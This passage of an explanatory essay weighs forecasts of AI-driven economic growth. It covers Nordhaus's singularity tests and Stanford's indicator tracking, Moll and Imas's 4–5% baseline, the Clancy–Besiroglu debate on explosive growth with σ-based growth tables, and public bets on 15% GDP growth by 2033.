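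His tests suggested that a singularity wasn't near. According to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of his results, growth in productivity and wages was slowing. The share of income going to capital was rising, but so slowly that it would take about a century to approach 100%. Computing would take more than a century to become the dominant part of the capital stock.

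One commenter objects that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of recent data and strong assumptions about technology. A more basic problem is that accelerating growth can look ordinary until shortly before it explodes. A century-long extrapolation assumes that the present trend will continue, but whether AI will break that trend is the point in dispute.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this work every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six indicators and adds others. It drops the ratio of capital to output, because machines that did all the work might produce so much that the ratio fell instead of rising. It also drops the direct test of whether capital can replace labour, which is the most important question but is hard to measure reliably. On 1 July 2026, the 12 indicators stood as follows:

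| Evidence of an AI-driven transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Growth in output, total productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share of income along supply chains |
| Mild | Real interest rates; growth in electricity generation; computing equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research assets |
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |

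"Mild" means that an indicator is above at least 80% of the values in the lab's simulations, which hold the underlying trend flat from 2010. About two or three of the 12 should reach that level by chance, and six did. But both of the "strong" indicators had been rising for years, and the lab deliberately counts a continuing rise as evidence. Growth in output and productivity, the most direct measures, has not departed from its trend. The lab sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation.

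### Explosive capabilities with 4–5% growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. But they consider economic growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They see 4–5% as a much more reasonable baseline.

They suggest asking how much richer we expect to be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. If growth speeds up late, it has to be faster to reach the same size. For example, if the economy grows by 2% a year for the first five years, it has to average 6.1% over the next ten to double within the 15 years.

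Moll and Imas agree that a standard growth model can produce an explosion. But they argue that double-digit growth would require all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of on things that need human contact, scarce materials or work that is hard to automate.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
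- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

Some of these conditions could partly make up for one another. For example, very fast automation might produce double-digit growth for a few years even if research improved only modestly. In the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and GDP growth reaches 15% a year, even though faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity.

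In that scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, compared with 8.3% in the "substantial" scenario and 1.6% in the "modest" one. The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios, but it reports a survey of 10,980 US adults whose median answers about AI's abilities and use roughly match the substantial scenario. The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation and doesn't allow for rapid progress in robotics, so it can't produce an intelligence explosion.

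### The case for much faster growth

Forecasts from people who work on AI are often far higher. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who suggests growth of 10–15% a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises planning for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

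In *The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, debated whether AI that could do most or all human tasks would lead to explosive economic growth. They defined this as growth of about 20% a year for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10–20%.

Besiroglu's main argument is that slow population growth has kept economic growth at about 2% a year, and that AI removes this limit because companies can add AI workers as fast as they can buy or improve chips. He adds that growth accelerated after the arrival of farming and again after the arrival of industry, and that several East Asian economies have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones.

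Clancy replies that automation is nothing new. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. If research also gets 1% harder each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%, much as it did in the twentieth century. An explosion requires AI to automate work much faster than this, or to automate all of it.

Besiroglu expects the economy to grow as fast. Earlier machines automated small parts of production and often required expensive changes to everything around them. An AI that can do whatever a person does could take over many tasks at once with less disruption. He also argues that as the remaining human tasks become more expensive, investors will have more reason to automate them. Once the last ones are automated, the economy could suddenly gain from all the productivity they had held back.

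Clancy doubts it will be so easy, because of what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks". Robots may be hard to build, crops and clinical trials take time, and some customers want a human performer or teacher. Licences and planning rules also slow things down. For example, Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in early 2026. Besiroglu answers that AI could run many experiments in parallel, design better ones and replace some with simulations. Clancy considers these replies speculative and doubts that economic models are reliable so far outside past experience.

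Erdil and Besiroglu made a fuller case in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They concluded that if AI automates nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not. They also observed that many objections depend on σ being low.

### What the two sides disagree about

The speed of automation and the value of σ explain much of the difference. Besiroglu argued that output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold even if a quarter of all tasks could never be automated. We can test this by applying the ceiling formula from Tadepalli's model to the whole economy. If AI labour is unlimited, people move to the remaining quarter of tasks, and nothing else is scarce, output rises about 7-fold for σ = 0.3, 16-fold for σ = 0.5 and 100-fold for σ = 0.7. The table spreads these gains evenly over different periods.

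| Time taken to automate 75% of work | Yearly growth if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 14% | 20% | 36% |
| 30 years | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| 100 years | 2% | 3% | 5% |

Growth exceeds 10% if automation takes 15 years, even at the low σ that Jones and Tonetti use, but never reaches 10% if automation takes a century. These figures overstate growth because land, machines and materials would also be scarce. Still, they suggest that anyone who cites weak links to rule out double-digit growth also has to argue that automation will be slow.

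Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones mainly about the timing of automation. It expects automation to come earlier than in any of his scenarios, so it forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The evidence on σ is also inconclusive. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

If Reed is right that AI can learn most jobs only by doing them in real businesses, automation can't get far ahead of adoption, and growth is likely to stay closer to what Moll and Imas expect. If AI researchers can build systems that learn new jobs quickly, physical work and regulation are more likely to determine how fast the economy grows.

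Some of the participants have bet on the result. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US GDP per person will rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%, so its members could think they will probably lose and still consider it a good bet.

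A narrow explosion could do harm even if the economy grew slowly. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman at software and ordinary at everything else could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.
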